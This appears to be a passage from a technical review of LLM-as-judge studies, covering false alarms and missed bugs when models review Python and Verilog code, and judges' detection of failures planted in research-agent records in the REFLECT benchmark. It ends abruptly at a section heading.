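When judges rejected sound code, they gave a logic error as the reason in 48.2% of their explanations, often without an input on which the code would fail. In another 14.1%, they invented a requirement. Complaints about style or speed were rare. The explanations were also unreliable when judges correctly rejected faulty code. In one faulty function, a loop that counts digits stops when the number reaches 12 instead of 0. The judge correctly predicted that the output would be wrong, but described the cause as missing logic rather than a wrong value. Across the five judges and three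 collections, judges identified the right kind of bug in only 38% to 75% of correct rejections. They identified the right symptom in over 90%, but this is easy because the symptom is usually just "incorrect output".

Jin and Chen also used the judge's proposed fix to check its verdict. If a judge rejects a function, a program runs the function and the fix on a set of tests. If both pass and behave alike, the fix was unnecessary, and the program changes the verdict to accept. This cut the average false-alarm rate on HumanEval from 54.8% to 16.3%, though misses rose slightly for most judges. But the filter relies on the benchmark's own tests, and a team with good tests could use them to check the code without a judge.

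### Why one study found leniency and the other strictness

GPT-4o was a judge in both studies, so the choice of model can't explain the difference. The tasks and prompts were very different.

| | Jain and colleagues | Jin and Chen, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the judge assesses | Comments on a student's program | A short function |
| What else it sees | The task, the faulty program, a proposed fix and test results | The task |
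| Errors | Natural, made by the models that wrote the comments | Planted |
| Faulty items | About 7.5% | Half |
| Faulty items accepted | Usually over 75% | 0–23% for the three commercial judges |
| Sound items rejected | Usually under 4% | 23–88% for the three commercial judges |

The prompt in Jain and colleagues' study presents the comments and the fix as the work of a teaching assistant. The judge must find the student's mistakes, then look at how the fix corrects them, and only then assess each comment. The comment in the prompt's worked example is valid. The prompt includes a warning that comments may be invalid, but a judge that follows these steps starts by assuming the fix is right, even though the same model wrote both the comments and the fix.

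Jin and Chen's prompt gives the judge the role of a senior engineer who reviews code. In the longest version, the judge reads in advance that a "no" must come with an explanation and a repair, which may lead it to look for something to repair. GPT-4o's false alarms rose with each addition to the prompt, which supports this explanation. Jain and colleagues didn't compare their prompt with a more neutral one, so there is no such evidence for theirs.

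The prompts probably don't explain the whole difference between the two studies' results. If they changed only how readily a judge rejects, the judges in both studies would be about equally good at telling faulty items from sound ones. A typical judge in Jain and colleagues' study rejected at most 25% of the invalid comments and about 4% of the valid ones, a gap of at most about 21 points. With the verdict-only prompt on HumanEval, GPT-4o rejected 97.6% of the faulty functions and 26.2% of the sound ones, a gap of 71 points. So the comments were also harder to judge. A judge can find a bug in a short function by tracing the code, but a wrong comment may describe a real mistake and suggest a bad fix. The judge may also share the misunderstanding that led another model to write the comment.

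### Newer judges and real bugs

Most of these judges date from 2023 to 2025. Reasoning training appears to help them judge code. In *CodeJudgeBench* (2025), where judges pick the better of two pieces of code, reasoning-trained models consistently outperformed ordinary ones, which scored below 60%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tests more recent models on natural bugs in 1,800 real code changes. Counting only its top five comments, the best reviewer, which used Claude Opus 5, named 79.6% of the bugs that people had found before the change was merged and 64.2% of those they found afterwards. The bugs found afterwards are probably harder to spot, since human reviewers had already missed them.

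## RTLReviewBench: hardware code, missed bugs and false alarms

Unlike software, a chip can't be patched after it is manufactured. Design bugs can cost billions of dollars, according to *ChipBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that help design chips. Engineers therefore simulate a design many times before building it, and a model that could spot bugs just by reading the code would save some of that work. In November 2026 Mahmud tested how well twelve models do this.

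### What the judges read

Register-transfer-level (RTL) code describes a digital circuit as a set of registers, which store values, and the logic that works out their next values at each tick of a clock. This module, in the language Verilog, is a counter that runs from 0 to 15 and starts again:

```verilog
module counter(input clk, input reset, output reg [3:0] count);
  always @(posedge clk)
    if (reset) count <= 0;
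    else       count <= count + 1;
endmodule
```

The term `posedge clk` means the moment the clock signal rises. If the designer writes `posedge clk or posedge reset` instead, the counter goes back to zero as soon as the reset signal comes on, without waiting for the clock. Both versions are legal and common, and either is wrong only if the specification requires the other.

RTLReviewBench has 114 designs. Each comes with a written specification, a module that passes the design's tests, and a module that compiles but fails them. In 97 designs, the faulty module contains a natural error that Qwen2.5-Coder, a family of open models from Alibaba, made when writing the module from the specification. Zhu and Ranawat (2026) collected these failures in *What Do RTL Repair Benchmarks Actually Measure?* In the other 17 designs, engineers planted a fault by hand for *ChipBench*. The modules have a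 median length of 22 lines and a maximum of 134.

Mahmud dropped tasks that had an incomplete specification or a comment that gave away the answer. The judge sees the specification and one module of a pair, and returns a verdict, a confidence and a short reason. It can't run the code or see the other module.

The judge is also told not to repair anything, because a successful repair doesn't prove that a model found the bug. When Zhu and Ranawat gave Claude Opus 4.6 a specification and a faulty module, it produced a working module 51.6% of the time, compared with 70.0% when it had only the specification. GPT-5.5 did slightly better with the faulty module (81.5%) than without it (76.9%), but it too could usually write a working module from the specification alone.

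### Twelve judges

Results are in per cent except in the last column, which gives the median length in tokens of the judge's output, including any hidden reasoning, on the modules it got right.

| Judge | Accuracy | Bugs missed | Sound modules rejected | Both modules right | Output length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5, thinking | 97.4 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 94.7 | 555 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 97.4 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 94.7 | 477 |
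| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.9 | 0.9 | 5.3 | 93.9 | 903 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93.4 | 0.0 | 13.2 | 86.8 | 431 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.0 | 2.6 | 11.4 | 87.7 | 384 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 91.7 | 1.8 | 14.9 | 84.2 | 620 |
| o4-mini | 90.8 | 2.6 | 15.8 | 82.5 | 874 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.8 | 3.5 | 28.9 | 69.3 | 70 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 78.9 | 3.5 | 38.6 | 57.9 | 84 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 71.9 | 2.6 | 53.5 | 45.6 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 69.7 | 1.8 | 58.8 | 40.4 | 79 |
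| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.2 | 26.3 | 41.2 | 36.0 | 29 |

Eleven of the twelve judges missed at most 3.5% of the bugs, while the false-alarm rate ranged from 2% to 59%. Together, the twelve judges rejected 325 sound modules and missed 59 bugs. Llama accounts for 30 of those misses, and the other eleven judges raised nearly ten false alarms for each bug they missed. Jin and Chen's judges were similarly overstrict with Python.

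The best models do not "routinely reject" correct code, despite the claim in the paper's title. Claude Haiku 5.5 missed four bugs and rejected only two sound modules. False alarms are a serious problem for the weakest judges, especially in real use, where most modules are sound.

Claude Haiku 5.5, a small and cheap model, beat the larger, older Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Extended thinking did not change its accuracy. It made only six errors without thinking, so it had little room to improve. It was also already writing at length, and thinking added only about 80 tokens to its typical output.

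The judges' scores tracked output length more closely than model size. The seven judges that wrote more than 380 tokens all scored above 90%, and the five that wrote fewer than 100 all scored below 84%. This is only a correlation, but GPT-5.4, a flagship model, did worse than the older o4-mini, which wrote twelve times as much. The judges that wrote little were also overconfident. Gemma reported full confidence on 224 of the 228 modules and got 48 of them wrong, so a developer couldn't use its confidence to filter out the wrong verdicts.

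### Why judges rejected sound modules

Mahmud found three recurring causes. One is misapplying a rule of Verilog. For example, one correct module shifts a four-bit number to the left and stores the result in eight bits. Gemini 3.8 Flash rejected it with 98% confidence on the grounds that the shift would lose the top bits. But Verilog widens the number to eight bits before shifting, because the destination has eight.

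Judges also invented requirements about timing, reset style or coding conventions that weren't in the specification. Others rejected constructs that are legal in SystemVerilog but not in Verilog, the older version of the language. Of GPT-4.1 mini's 61 false rejections, 27 were about bit widths, state encodings and similar technical rules, 22 about timing and reset, and 9 about dialect or undefined values. In the other three, the model's explanation contradicted its verdict.

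All twelve judges rejected one module that was labeled correct, and they were right. Its specification includes a Karnaugh map, a grid that shows the required output for every combination of inputs. For one combination, the map requires a 1 but the module returns a 0, and the module's tests miss the error. This mislabeled module accounts for twelve of the 325 false alarms, including one of the two counted against Claude Haiku 5.5.

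### Six bugs that were not bugs

The benchmark originally had 120 pairs. Mahmud looked closely at the supposedly faulty modules that had failed only a few comparisons in their tests, and found six whose logic was correct and that had failed because of how the simulator works.

Three of them went wrong at the start of the simulation. One module copies its input to its output, but it uses a form of Verilog that the simulator runs only when the input changes. Until the first change, the output has no value, so 2 of the 100 comparisons failed. In the other two cases, the reference module sets its register to zero before the first clock tick. The specification doesn't require this, and the instruction has no counterpart in a real circuit. The module under test had no such line and failed a single comparison.

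The other three contain a delay, such as `#10`, which tells the simulator to wait before updating a value. The test clock changes every 5 time units, so the correct output arrived too late for the comparison.

The judges accepted the six modules from these pairs in 59 of 72 verdicts, and the benchmark counted each acceptance as a missed bug. Those 59 verdicts made up half of the 118 apparent misses. Removing the six pairs cut the pooled miss rate from 8.2% to 4.3%.

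The faulty labels could also have led a researcher who hadn't checked them to conclude wrongly that fine-tuned models write bugs that judges can't detect. The three modules with delays all came from a fine-tuned version of the model that wrote the faulty code. With those modules included, most judges seemed to miss 30% to 50% of that version's bugs, but nine of the twelve judges missed none once the modules were removed.

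Zhu and Ranawat had already run into the same problem with repairs. They asked GPT-5.5 to repair 79 faulty modules, with and without the specification. When the simulator compared every clock cycle, the specification seemed to lower the success rate from 75.9% to 64.6%. When they skipped only the first cycle, it raised the rate from 91.1% to 98.7%. The specification also raised the rate, from 89.9% to 98.7%, under a formal equivalence check, which tries to prove mathematically that two designs behave alike.

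Mahmud didn't run such a check, and did the audit after the judges gave their verdicts. The audit also concentrated on modules labelled faulty. The Karnaugh map shows that a module labelled sound can have a bug that its tests don't reach, so a few more of the false alarms may be real bugs.

### Natural errors and mutants on the same designs

Zhu and Ranawat's collection also includes mutants, and for 42 of the designs Mahmud had a sound module, a version with a natural error, and a mutant. The twelve judges reviewed all of them, giving 504 verdicts on natural errors and 504 on mutants. They missed 28 natural errors (5.6%) and 9 mutants (1.8%).

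Both rounds used the same designs, so differences in difficulty between designs can't explain the gap in misses. Strictness can't explain it either, since the judges rejected sound modules about equally often in both rounds (22.0% and 20.6%). Llama made nine of the 28 misses in one round and four of the nine in the other, but the gap remains without it, at 19 to 5.

The evidence is weaker than the reported significance level (*p* < 0.001) suggests. The test treats the 504 verdicts as independent, but they come from only 42 designs, and a few bugs that fooled several judges could account for much of the gap. No single model's change in accuracy was significant after correction for the number of tests. The judges were also a little inconsistent. o4-mini rejected six of the 42 sound modules in one round and three of the same 42 in the other.

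Mahmud suggests that a mutant is easy to catch because it changes a single visible symbol, while a model's own bug is in code that the model wrote to look right. The study doesn't test this, but its results for different kinds of mutant allow a rough check. Those results cover all 50 mutants, including eight on designs outside the comparison.

| Change to the sound module | Missed |
|---|---|
| Plus for minus, or bitwise AND for OR | 1 of 168 |
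| Logical AND for OR | 0 of 132 |
| "Equal" for "not equal" | 1 of 120 |
| The two outcomes of a choice swapped | 6 of 120 |
| A number off by one | 1 of 36 |
| Reset signal read the wrong way round | 1 of 24 |

A swapped choice would turn "if reset, go to zero, otherwise add one" into "if reset, add one, otherwise go to zero". The line has the right symbols in the wrong order. Judges missed these mutants 5.0% of the time, nearly as often as they missed the natural errors, but missed the other mutants only 0.8% of the time. This fits Mahmud's explanation, though there were only ten such mutants, and one or two difficult ones could have produced all six misses.

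Another plausible explanation is that the changed line in a mutant clashes with the correct code around it, which a judge may notice without consulting the specification. But a model that misreads the specification can write a module that is consistently wrong. For example, one natural error in the benchmark is a reset that doesn't wait for the clock, although the specification requires everything to happen on the clock's rising edge. Nothing in the code looks out of place, and this was the only bug that Gemini 3.1 Pro missed.

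Research on ordinary software supports the same conclusion. In *BugPilot* (2025), coding agents added features to existing programs and sometimes broke the code by accident. These bugs were harder for three models than bugs an agent had introduced on purpose or bugs made by altering code until a test failed.

For hardware, natural errors lead to only about four more misses per hundred faulty modules than mutants do. But a team that tests its judge only on mutants would expect about a third as many misses as it will actually get. The gap may be larger in practice, because the natural errors here come from fairly weak models, and stronger models may write subtler bugs.

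### Reason before verdict

Mahmud's standard prompt asked for the verdict first and the reason second. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends only on what came before, so a reason written after the verdict can't influence it.

In 15 responses, the judge gave a verdict and then gave reasoning that supported the opposite one. One specification asked for an XNOR gate, whose output is 1 when its two inputs are equal. Gemma accepted the module, then worked through the logic and wrote: "This is XOR. The spec asks for XNOR. The implementation is buggy." When the judges gave their reasoning before the verdict, they got all 15 cases right.

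The improved prompt put the reason before the verdict and told the judge to trace the signals and timing step by step. To separate the effects, Mahmud tested every combination of the two changes on the three models that had gained the most. The results are in per cent.

| Judge | Prompt | Accuracy | Bugs missed | Sound modules rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Verdict first | 69.7 | 1.8 | 58.8 |
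| | Verdict first, told to trace | 67.1 | 3.5 | 61.4 |
| | Reason first | 77.6 | 10.5 | 33.3 |
| | Reason first, told to trace | 86.0 | 8.8 | 19.3 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Verdict first | 71.9 | 2.6 | 53.5 |
| | Verdict first, told to trace | 68.9 | 3.5 | 58.8 |
| | Reason first | 81.6 | 13.2 | 23.7 |
| | Reason first, told to trace | 83.8 | 14.0 | 18.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Verdict first | 78.9 | 3.5 | 38.6 |
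| | Verdict first, told to trace | 80.7 | 1.8 | 34.2 |
| | Reason first | 85.1 | 2.6 | 27.2 |
| | Reason first, told to trace | 90.4 | 3.5 | 15.8 |

Asking the judge to give its reason before its verdict raised accuracy by 8 points on average and lengthened GPT-4.1's typical output only from 83 tokens to 110. Telling the judge to trace the logic after giving its verdict roughly tripled the output and didn't help. The two changes together raised accuracy by 13 points.

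The GPT models improved but also missed more bugs. GPT-4.1 mini rejected 40 fewer sound modules but missed 13 more faulty ones. Gemma improved without missing more bugs. Llama mostly became more lenient. It rejected fewer sound modules and missed more bugs, and its accuracy rose by less than one point.

Judges that already reasoned at length changed little. Gemini 3.1 Pro with the new prompt had the best result in the study, scoring 98.2% and missing no bugs.

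Earlier work had found similar effects. In *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024), GPT-3.5 Turbo did much worse on a letter puzzle when it had to answer in a fixed data format, because it always filled in the answer before the reason. In *LLM as a Scorer* (2024), GPT-4 gave the same dialogues an average score of 5.34 when it wrote its reasons first and 3.26 when it wrote the score first. This shows that order changes the score, but not which score is better. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) compared judges with and without reasoning before the verdict. On its harder test, removing the reasoning often hurt weaker judges a lot but did not hurt a few of the strongest.

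Judges also contradict themselves outside hardware review. In *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) found that five small open judges opened with one verdict and then reasoned their way to the other on up to 5.5% of pairs. Every prompt in Jin and Chen's study asked for the verdict first, even when it also asked for an explanation. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 61 cases, and in 93% of them it rejected the code and then defended it in the explanation. Gemini 2.0 Flash usually did the reverse, accepting code and then describing a fault in it.

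Zhang and colleagues found evidence against putting the reason first. They had two open models decide whether answers to medical and scientific questions met a list of criteria. Giving the verdict before the critique was the most accurate order in five of eight settings. It also gave the best results in 12 of 16 comparisons when they used the verdicts to train other models. They suggest that a weak judge may write a wrong critique and then follow it. Their answer key came from a vote of three stronger models, so it is less certain than a simulator's result. The two findings are compatible if reasoning first helps mainly when the judge can work out the answer step by step, as it can for a short circuit.

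### Asking five times

Mahmud also had three judges each review every module five times, with some randomness in their output, and took the majority verdict. This never raised accuracy and lowered it by up to 1.3 points. All five verdicts were the same on 93% to 94% of the modules, so voting could correct very few errors. GPT-5.4 was wrong all five times on 28 modules and gave mixed verdicts on only 16. Even if the majority had been right on all 16, it would have scored 87.7%, less than the 88.6% it reached when it reviewed each module once and gave its reason before its verdict.

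Different models make more varied mistakes, but voting across them helped little. A majority vote of three models from different developers scored 98.2% when Mahmud picked the trio after seeing the results. When Mahmud chose the trio using different modules from those used for scoring, the vote only matched the best single judge, at 97.4%.

Agreement between two models may be more useful for deciding which modules need a closer look. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same verdict on 219 of the 228 modules, and that verdict matched the label on 217. One of the other two was the module with the wrong Karnaugh map. An engineer could accept the shared verdicts and simulate only the nine modules on which the models disagreed.

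Most judges were more reliable when they saw both modules at once. GPT-4.1 picked the correct module in both orders for 62% of the pairs, but classified both modules correctly for only 40% when it saw them separately. Llama changed its choice in 20 of the 114 pairs when the modules swapped places, usually picking whichever came first.

### Right verdict, wrong reason

Mahmud audited the explanations for all 1,309 rejections of faulty modules to find out how often judges rejected a module without identifying its bug. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reviewed each explanation without being told which model had written it. Using the specification, both modules and the simulator's output, they decided whether the explanation named the real defect, named one that didn't exist, or was too vague to tell. Gemini 3.1 Pro settled the 97 disagreements.

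The explanation identified the real defect in 94% of cases. In 50 cases it gave a false one, and a human check confirmed 48 of those. Llama rejected 74% of the faulty modules but correctly explained only 41% of them, and it gave all 23 vague explanations. GPT-4.1 gave a false reason for nine of the bugs it caught, and GPT-4.1 mini did so for eight.

The module with the wrong kind of reset shows how misleading a plain score can be. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 rejected it because of a legal SystemVerilog construct and didn't mention the reset. Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly treated the construct as legal but missed the reset error and accepted the module. It made fewer mistakes than the other two, but it was the only one that lost a point.

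The 94% is well above the rates that Jin and Chen found for Python. Part of the difference probably comes from the marking. Jin and Chen required the explanation to match a category of bug, while Mahmud's panel could accept a partial description of the real defect.

The panel's two main members agreed on 93% of the explanations, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.54 because almost all the explanations were good. Both members rated explanations from their own developer's models more generously, by up to 9 points in Claude Sonnet 4.6's case. A spot check of 96 explanations the panel approved found no invented defects, so the overall figure is probably about right.

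### How far the results reach

Much of the study depends on decisions by Mahmud, the sole author, about which labels were faulty and why judges had gone wrong. The data, the code and all 17,623 model responses are public, so others can check them.

The results cover one hardware language and single modules of at most 134 lines, short enough for a judge to read at once. Real designs connect many modules, and engineers usually review changes to working code and can run a simulator. The specifications and sound modules for 97 of the designs come from VerilogEval, a public benchmark, so some judges may have seen them in training. Judges scored lower on the 17 newer designs from *ChipBench*, but those are also longer. Judges also raised the most false alarms on the sound modules from *ChipBench*.

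Few of the twelve judges were frontier models. Half were small or open models, and the group didn't include GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8, which Zhu and Ranawat tested on repairs. A strong result from a small model like Claude Haiku 5.5 suggests that newer and larger models would do at least as well on modules this short. To give future judges a harder test, Mahmud set aside the 22 designs that at least half of the twelve had got wrong. The best judges got both modules right on 77% of those, but the designs were selected using these judges' mistakes, so the figure can't fairly compare them with newer models.

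## REFLECT: failures planted in the work of research agents

Mahmud's judges read modules of at most 134 lines. A research agent is a language model that searches for sources and writes a cited report from them. Judging its work takes far more reading, and the mistakes may be in the search as well as in the report. In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues planted failures in the work of such agents. In May 2026 they tested fourteen judges on their benchmark, REFLECT, which has 472 matched pairs.

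### What a research agent leaves behind

The agent's record begins with the user's question. At each step after that, the agent writes out its reasoning, calls a tool such as a search engine, and receives the tool's response. After the last step, it writes its report. One user asked for the latest results from experiments that look for WIMPs, a proposed kind of dark-matter particle. The agent noted that it had results from one detector, XENONnT, and needed results from others, so it searched next for another detector, PandaX-4T.

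A judge can mark the report alone or the whole record. Marking the whole record is slower, but a judge that reads only the report is unlikely to notice when a fluent report rests on searches that missed half the subject.

Wang, He and colleagues took records from two research agents, Dr. Tulu and Tongyi DeepResearch, and reports from Dr. Tulu and a public test set, DeepResearch Bench. They listed 17 kinds of failure from earlier research and checked the list against mistakes that agents had made on their own.

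| Failure | Pairs | What the edit does |
|---|---|---|
| **Reasoning** | **140** | |
| Fabricated evidence | 35 | Adds a finding that no source contains |
| Omitted evidence | 36 | Drops findings the agent had retrieved |
| Shallow reflection | 40 | Restates the task without saying what is still missing |
| Stalled search | 29 | Repeats an earlier search |
| **Tool use** | **132** | |
| Wrong tool | 11 | Calls a tool that can't supply what the user needs |
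| Dropped constraint | 11 | Leaves a condition of the request out of the call |
| Wrong argument | 28 | Changes a name, number or date in the call |
| Irrelevant result | 28 | Makes the tool return material the call didn't ask for |
| Wrong source | 28 | Credits a claim to a source that doesn't support it |
| Invented content | 26 | Adds a fact that no retrieved source contains |
| **Report** | **200** | |
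| Incomplete coverage | 28 | Thins out part of the answer |
| Off topic | 30 | Drifts away from the question |
| Bad citation | 26 | Breaks the link between a claim and its source |
| Missing support | 28 | Keeps a conclusion but removes the evidence for it |
| False claim | 29 | Changes a fact |
| Poor expression | 30 | Adds a language error or clumsy wording |
| Incoherence | 29 | Makes parts of the report contradict each other |

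A language model rewrote one step of the record or one passage of the report and left the rest unchanged. The two annotators who checked the pairs agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86.

The edits vary widely in how much harm they do. The dark-matter agent searches for XENONnT again instead of moving on to PandaX-4T. A report on selenium in crops has "selenite" in place of "selenate", a different compound, which makes the claim false. A report on differential equations has "admit" in place of "admits", and nothing else changes. Natural failures can be much cruder. One agent's report on Canada's policy on autonomous weapons began sensibly, then broke down into long strings of repeated words.

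One published example has the kind of flaw that the researchers wanted to avoid. The editing model had to add invented statistics to an agent's plan for answering a question about tax rates. It apparently mistook the full stop in "U.S." for the end of a sentence and inserted the first statistic there, in the middle of the phrase "U.S. federal taxes". A judge could mark this version down for the garbled sentence without noticing that the statistic was false.

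A planted failure also doesn't affect the rest of the record. The agent that repeated its XENONnT search still writes the same report, because the edit changed only that step. A judge that grades mainly on the result therefore has some reason to give both records the same mark. And when a tool returns irrelevant material, as it does in 28 of the pairs, a judge might reasonably attribute the failure to the tool rather than the agent.

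### Marking the whole record

In the main experiment, the judge read a whole record or report and marked it from 1 to 5 on several criteria, which were averaged to give the score. For records, the criteria were coherence, agreement with the evidence, density of information, and how well the final answer combines its sources. The judge marked the original and edited versions separately, and under the strict rule a tie counted as a miss.

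The best results were 45.7% on reasoning, 54.5% on tool use and 47.5% on reports. A judge that gave random marks on the four criteria would score the original higher in about 45% of pairs, because two averages of four marks rarely tie. Real judges mark much more consistently than that, so the comparison is a little unfair, but a score of 45.7% is by itself weak evidence that a judge can detect the planted failures.

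The table gives the results for six of the judges, in per cent. Each row groups the failures that the researchers scored together.

| Failure | Pairs | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All reasoning** | 140 | 37.1 | 26.4 | 19.3 | 24.1 | 45.7 | 0.0 |
| Shallow reflection | 40 | 40.0 | 30.0 | 15.0 | 20.0 | 57.5 | 0.0 |
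| Stalled search | 29 | 41.4 | 37.9 | 20.7 | 31.0 | 48.3 | 0.0 |
| Fabricated or omitted evidence | 71 | 33.8 | 19.7 | 21.1 | 23.5 | 38.0 | 0.0 |
| **All tool use** | 132 | 50.8 | 54.5 | 53.0 | 28.0 | 27.3 | 1.5 |
| Wrong tool | 11 | 90.9 | 63.6 | 81.8 | 54.5 | 36.4 | 0.0 |
| Faulty call or irrelevant result | 67 | 55.2 | 59.7 | 49.3 | 28.4 | 28.4 | 0.0 |
| Wrong source or invented content | 54 | 37.0 | 46.3 | 51.9 | 22.2 | 24.1 | 3.7 |
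| **All reports** | 200 | 38.0 | 47.5 | 35.0 | 32.5 | 46.5 | 39.5 |
| Incomplete or off topic | 58 | 39.7 | 39.7 | 29.3 | 41.4 | 43.1 | 34.5 |
| Bad citation, missing support or false claim | 83 | 33.7 | 51.8 | 37.3 | 30.1 | 43.4 | 34.9 |
| Poor expression | 30 | 36.7 | 43.3 | 26.7 | 23.3 | 43.3 | 50.0 |
| Incoherence | 29 | 48.3 | 55.2 | 48.3 | 31.0 | 65.5 | 51.7 |

No judge did well on all three parts. Opus 4.7 caught more than half of the failures in tool use but fewer than one in five in reasoning, while gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, showed almost the opposite pattern. GPT-5.4 spotted the wrong tool in ten of eleven cases but caught only 37% of the claims with a wrong or missing source. Use of the wrong tool is visible in a single line, but to catch a false attribution the judge has to find the source in the record and compare it with the claim.

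Wang, He and colleagues conclude that models built for agent work, such as GPT-5.3-Codex, are the strongest judges overall. Codex came first on tool use and on reports but only fifth of fourteen on reasoning, and its leads are small. On reports it caught 95 of the 200 failures and gpt-oss-120b caught 93. On tool use it caught 72 of 132, Opus 4.7 caught 70 and GPT-5.4 caught 67. Another sample of the same size could easily put these judges in a different order.

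Size and price don't predict how the judges rank either. The cheaper GPT-5 mini caught the same share of reasoning failures as GPT-5.4 (37.1%) and more of the report failures (43.5% to 38.0%), though it was 16 points behind on tool use. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 32.6% of the reasoning failures, while the newer and larger Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 24.1%. Among Alibaba's Qwen3 models, the 8-billion-parameter model caught 14.5% of the report failures, the 32-billion model 39.5%, and the 235-billion model only 27.0%. Very weak judges do stand out, since five of the fourteen caught fewer than 8% of the reasoning failures.

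### Marking one step at a time

The researchers also had four of the judges mark a single step instead of a whole record. The judge read the question, the steps up to that point, and one candidate for the next step. It then scored the candidate for relevance, quality and contribution. For reports, it marked one passage. The next table compares the two approaches, with results in per cent. The figures for records cover the 140 reasoning failures. Without a rubric, the judge gave one overall mark from 1 to 10.

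| Judge | Prompt | Reasoning: whole record | Reasoning: one step | Reports: whole report | Reports: one passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Rubric | 37.1 | 55.7 | 38.0 | 55.3 |
| | No rubric | 22.9 | 56.4 | 32.0 | 34.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Rubric | 24.1 | 55.4 | 32.5 | 56.9 |
| | No rubric | 25.0 | 55.7 | 12.5 | 23.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | Rubric | 0.0 | 21.4 | 39.5 | 45.5 |
| | No rubric | 0.0 | 34.3 | 14.5 | 37.6 |
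| Qwen3-8B | Rubric | 0.7 | 20.0 | 14.5 | 34.0 |
| | No rubric | 3.6 | 25.7 | 10.5 | 25.4 |

Detection improved in all sixteen comparisons, by 3 to 34 points, which is by far the most consistent result in the study. The improvement probably arises because one poor step among many good ones hardly changes a judge's overall impression, whereas a step-by-step judge marks that step on its own.

The abstract of *Time to REFLECT* reports that even the best judges score below 55%. That is true when they judge whole records, but GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored above 55% on single steps and single passages.

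However, REFLECT gives the judge the step where the failure was planted. In real use nobody knows where the failure is, so the judge has to mark every step, and a program has to turn those marks into a decision. If a record has 20 steps and one of them drops from 5 to 3, the average falls by only 0.1. The program could use the lowest mark instead, but then every extra step adds another chance of a false alarm. A judge that wrongly marks down 5% of sound steps would flag 64% of sound 20-step records. REFLECT compares two versions of the same step, so it doesn't measure how often a judge would give a sound step a low mark.

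### Failures that show only in the whole

The improvement varied with the kind of failure. With GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, marking single steps or passages worked best for stalled searches in records and for missing support, poor expression and incomplete coverage in reports. A judge can recognise a stalled search while marking a single step because it also sees the earlier steps, where the agent already ran that search.

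Whole-record marking was better for shallow reflection and for reports that drift off topic. One user asked for studies of the clothing colours that young men prefer. In the original record, the agent notes that its first search was too broad and lists better search terms. In the edited record, it only restates what it is looking for. That passage is relevant and accurate, so a judge that sees only the passage may find nothing wrong. In an example of drift, a judge has to remember that the user asked about the institutional reasons for adopting digital teaching to notice that a well-written passage about the design of online courses is off topic.

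In their introduction, Wang, He and colleagues write that fine-grained judging helps most with large structural failures that span several stages. Their breakdown by failure type suggests the opposite, because whole-record judging did better on failures that depend on the wider context. A developer could run both methods and flag a record when either finds a problem, but the false alarms from both would add up.

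### Rubrics and written reasoning

The rubric that made GPT-4-Turbo miss more errors in the FBI test improved detection on REFLECT's reports for all four judges, whether they marked whole reports or single passages. The gain was largest for Gemini 3.1 Pro on single passages, where detection rose from 23.2% to 56.9%.

The rubric was of little use on reasoning. It helped GPT-5.4 with whole records, adding 14 points, but on single steps it made almost no difference to GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro and lowered Qwen3-32B's detection from 34.3% to 21.4%. Wang, He and colleagues suggest that a rubric adds to the work of a judge that is already reading a long record. The judge has to find the evidence for each criterion, keep similar criteria apart and settle on several scores instead of one, and a weak judge may do all of this badly. They recommend rubrics written for the particular task.

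The report criteria, which include relevance, factual accuracy, expression and synthesis, are also almost the same as the headings under which the researchers sorted the planted failures in reports. Listing the right faults in the rubric should help, as listing error types in a prompt did for omissions in reasoning.

Part of the gain may come from using more marks, as in FOCUS. An overall mark from 1 to 10 changes only if the judge thinks the flaw is worth a full point. More marks can't explain the whole gain, though, because for the two stronger judges, three marks gave almost the same result as one on single steps.

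The researchers also tested chain-of-thought prompts. In the version without a rubric, the judge wrote two or three sentences about the record's strengths and weaknesses before marking it. Written reasoning increased the benefit of the rubric mainly for stronger judges marking reports, and its effect was mixed for records.

REFLECT measured the gap between detection with and without a rubric, and how that gap changed when the judge wrote its reasoning first. A wider gap can mean that reasoning helped the judge use the rubric, or that it made the judge worse without one. The result therefore supports combining reasoning with a rubric when a strong judge evaluates reports, but it provides less evidence about whether reasoning improves a judge that has no rubric.

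### Finding the sound record among several

To imitate best-of-N selection, Wang, He and colleagues grouped each original with four to seven faulty versions, each with a different planted failure. The judge succeeded only if it scored the original strictly higher than every faulty version.

Accuracy was lower than when scoring single pairs, and it fell most for records. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of comparing several long records, while reports are shorter and easier to compare. But their formula for success uses a separate score for each candidate, and a group fails if even one faulty version ties with or outscores the original. Much of the fall therefore comes from requiring the original to beat four faulty versions instead of one. A judge that scored at random would put the original ahead in a little under half of the pairs, but in a little under a fifth of the groups.

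The rule underrates systems that break ties at random, since they would still pick the original some of the time. A wrong pick also does little harm here, since every candidate is the same record apart from one step. Real candidates usually differ much more, which can make the best one easier to find and a bad choice more harmful.

Among the commercial judges, more expensive settings usually detected more failures. Pairwise comparison with chain of thought gave the best results, but it is expensive because the judge has to read two long texts and write out its reasoning. Extra spending helped less on records than on reports, because records are longer and judges did worse on them anyway.

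### How many of the misses are ties

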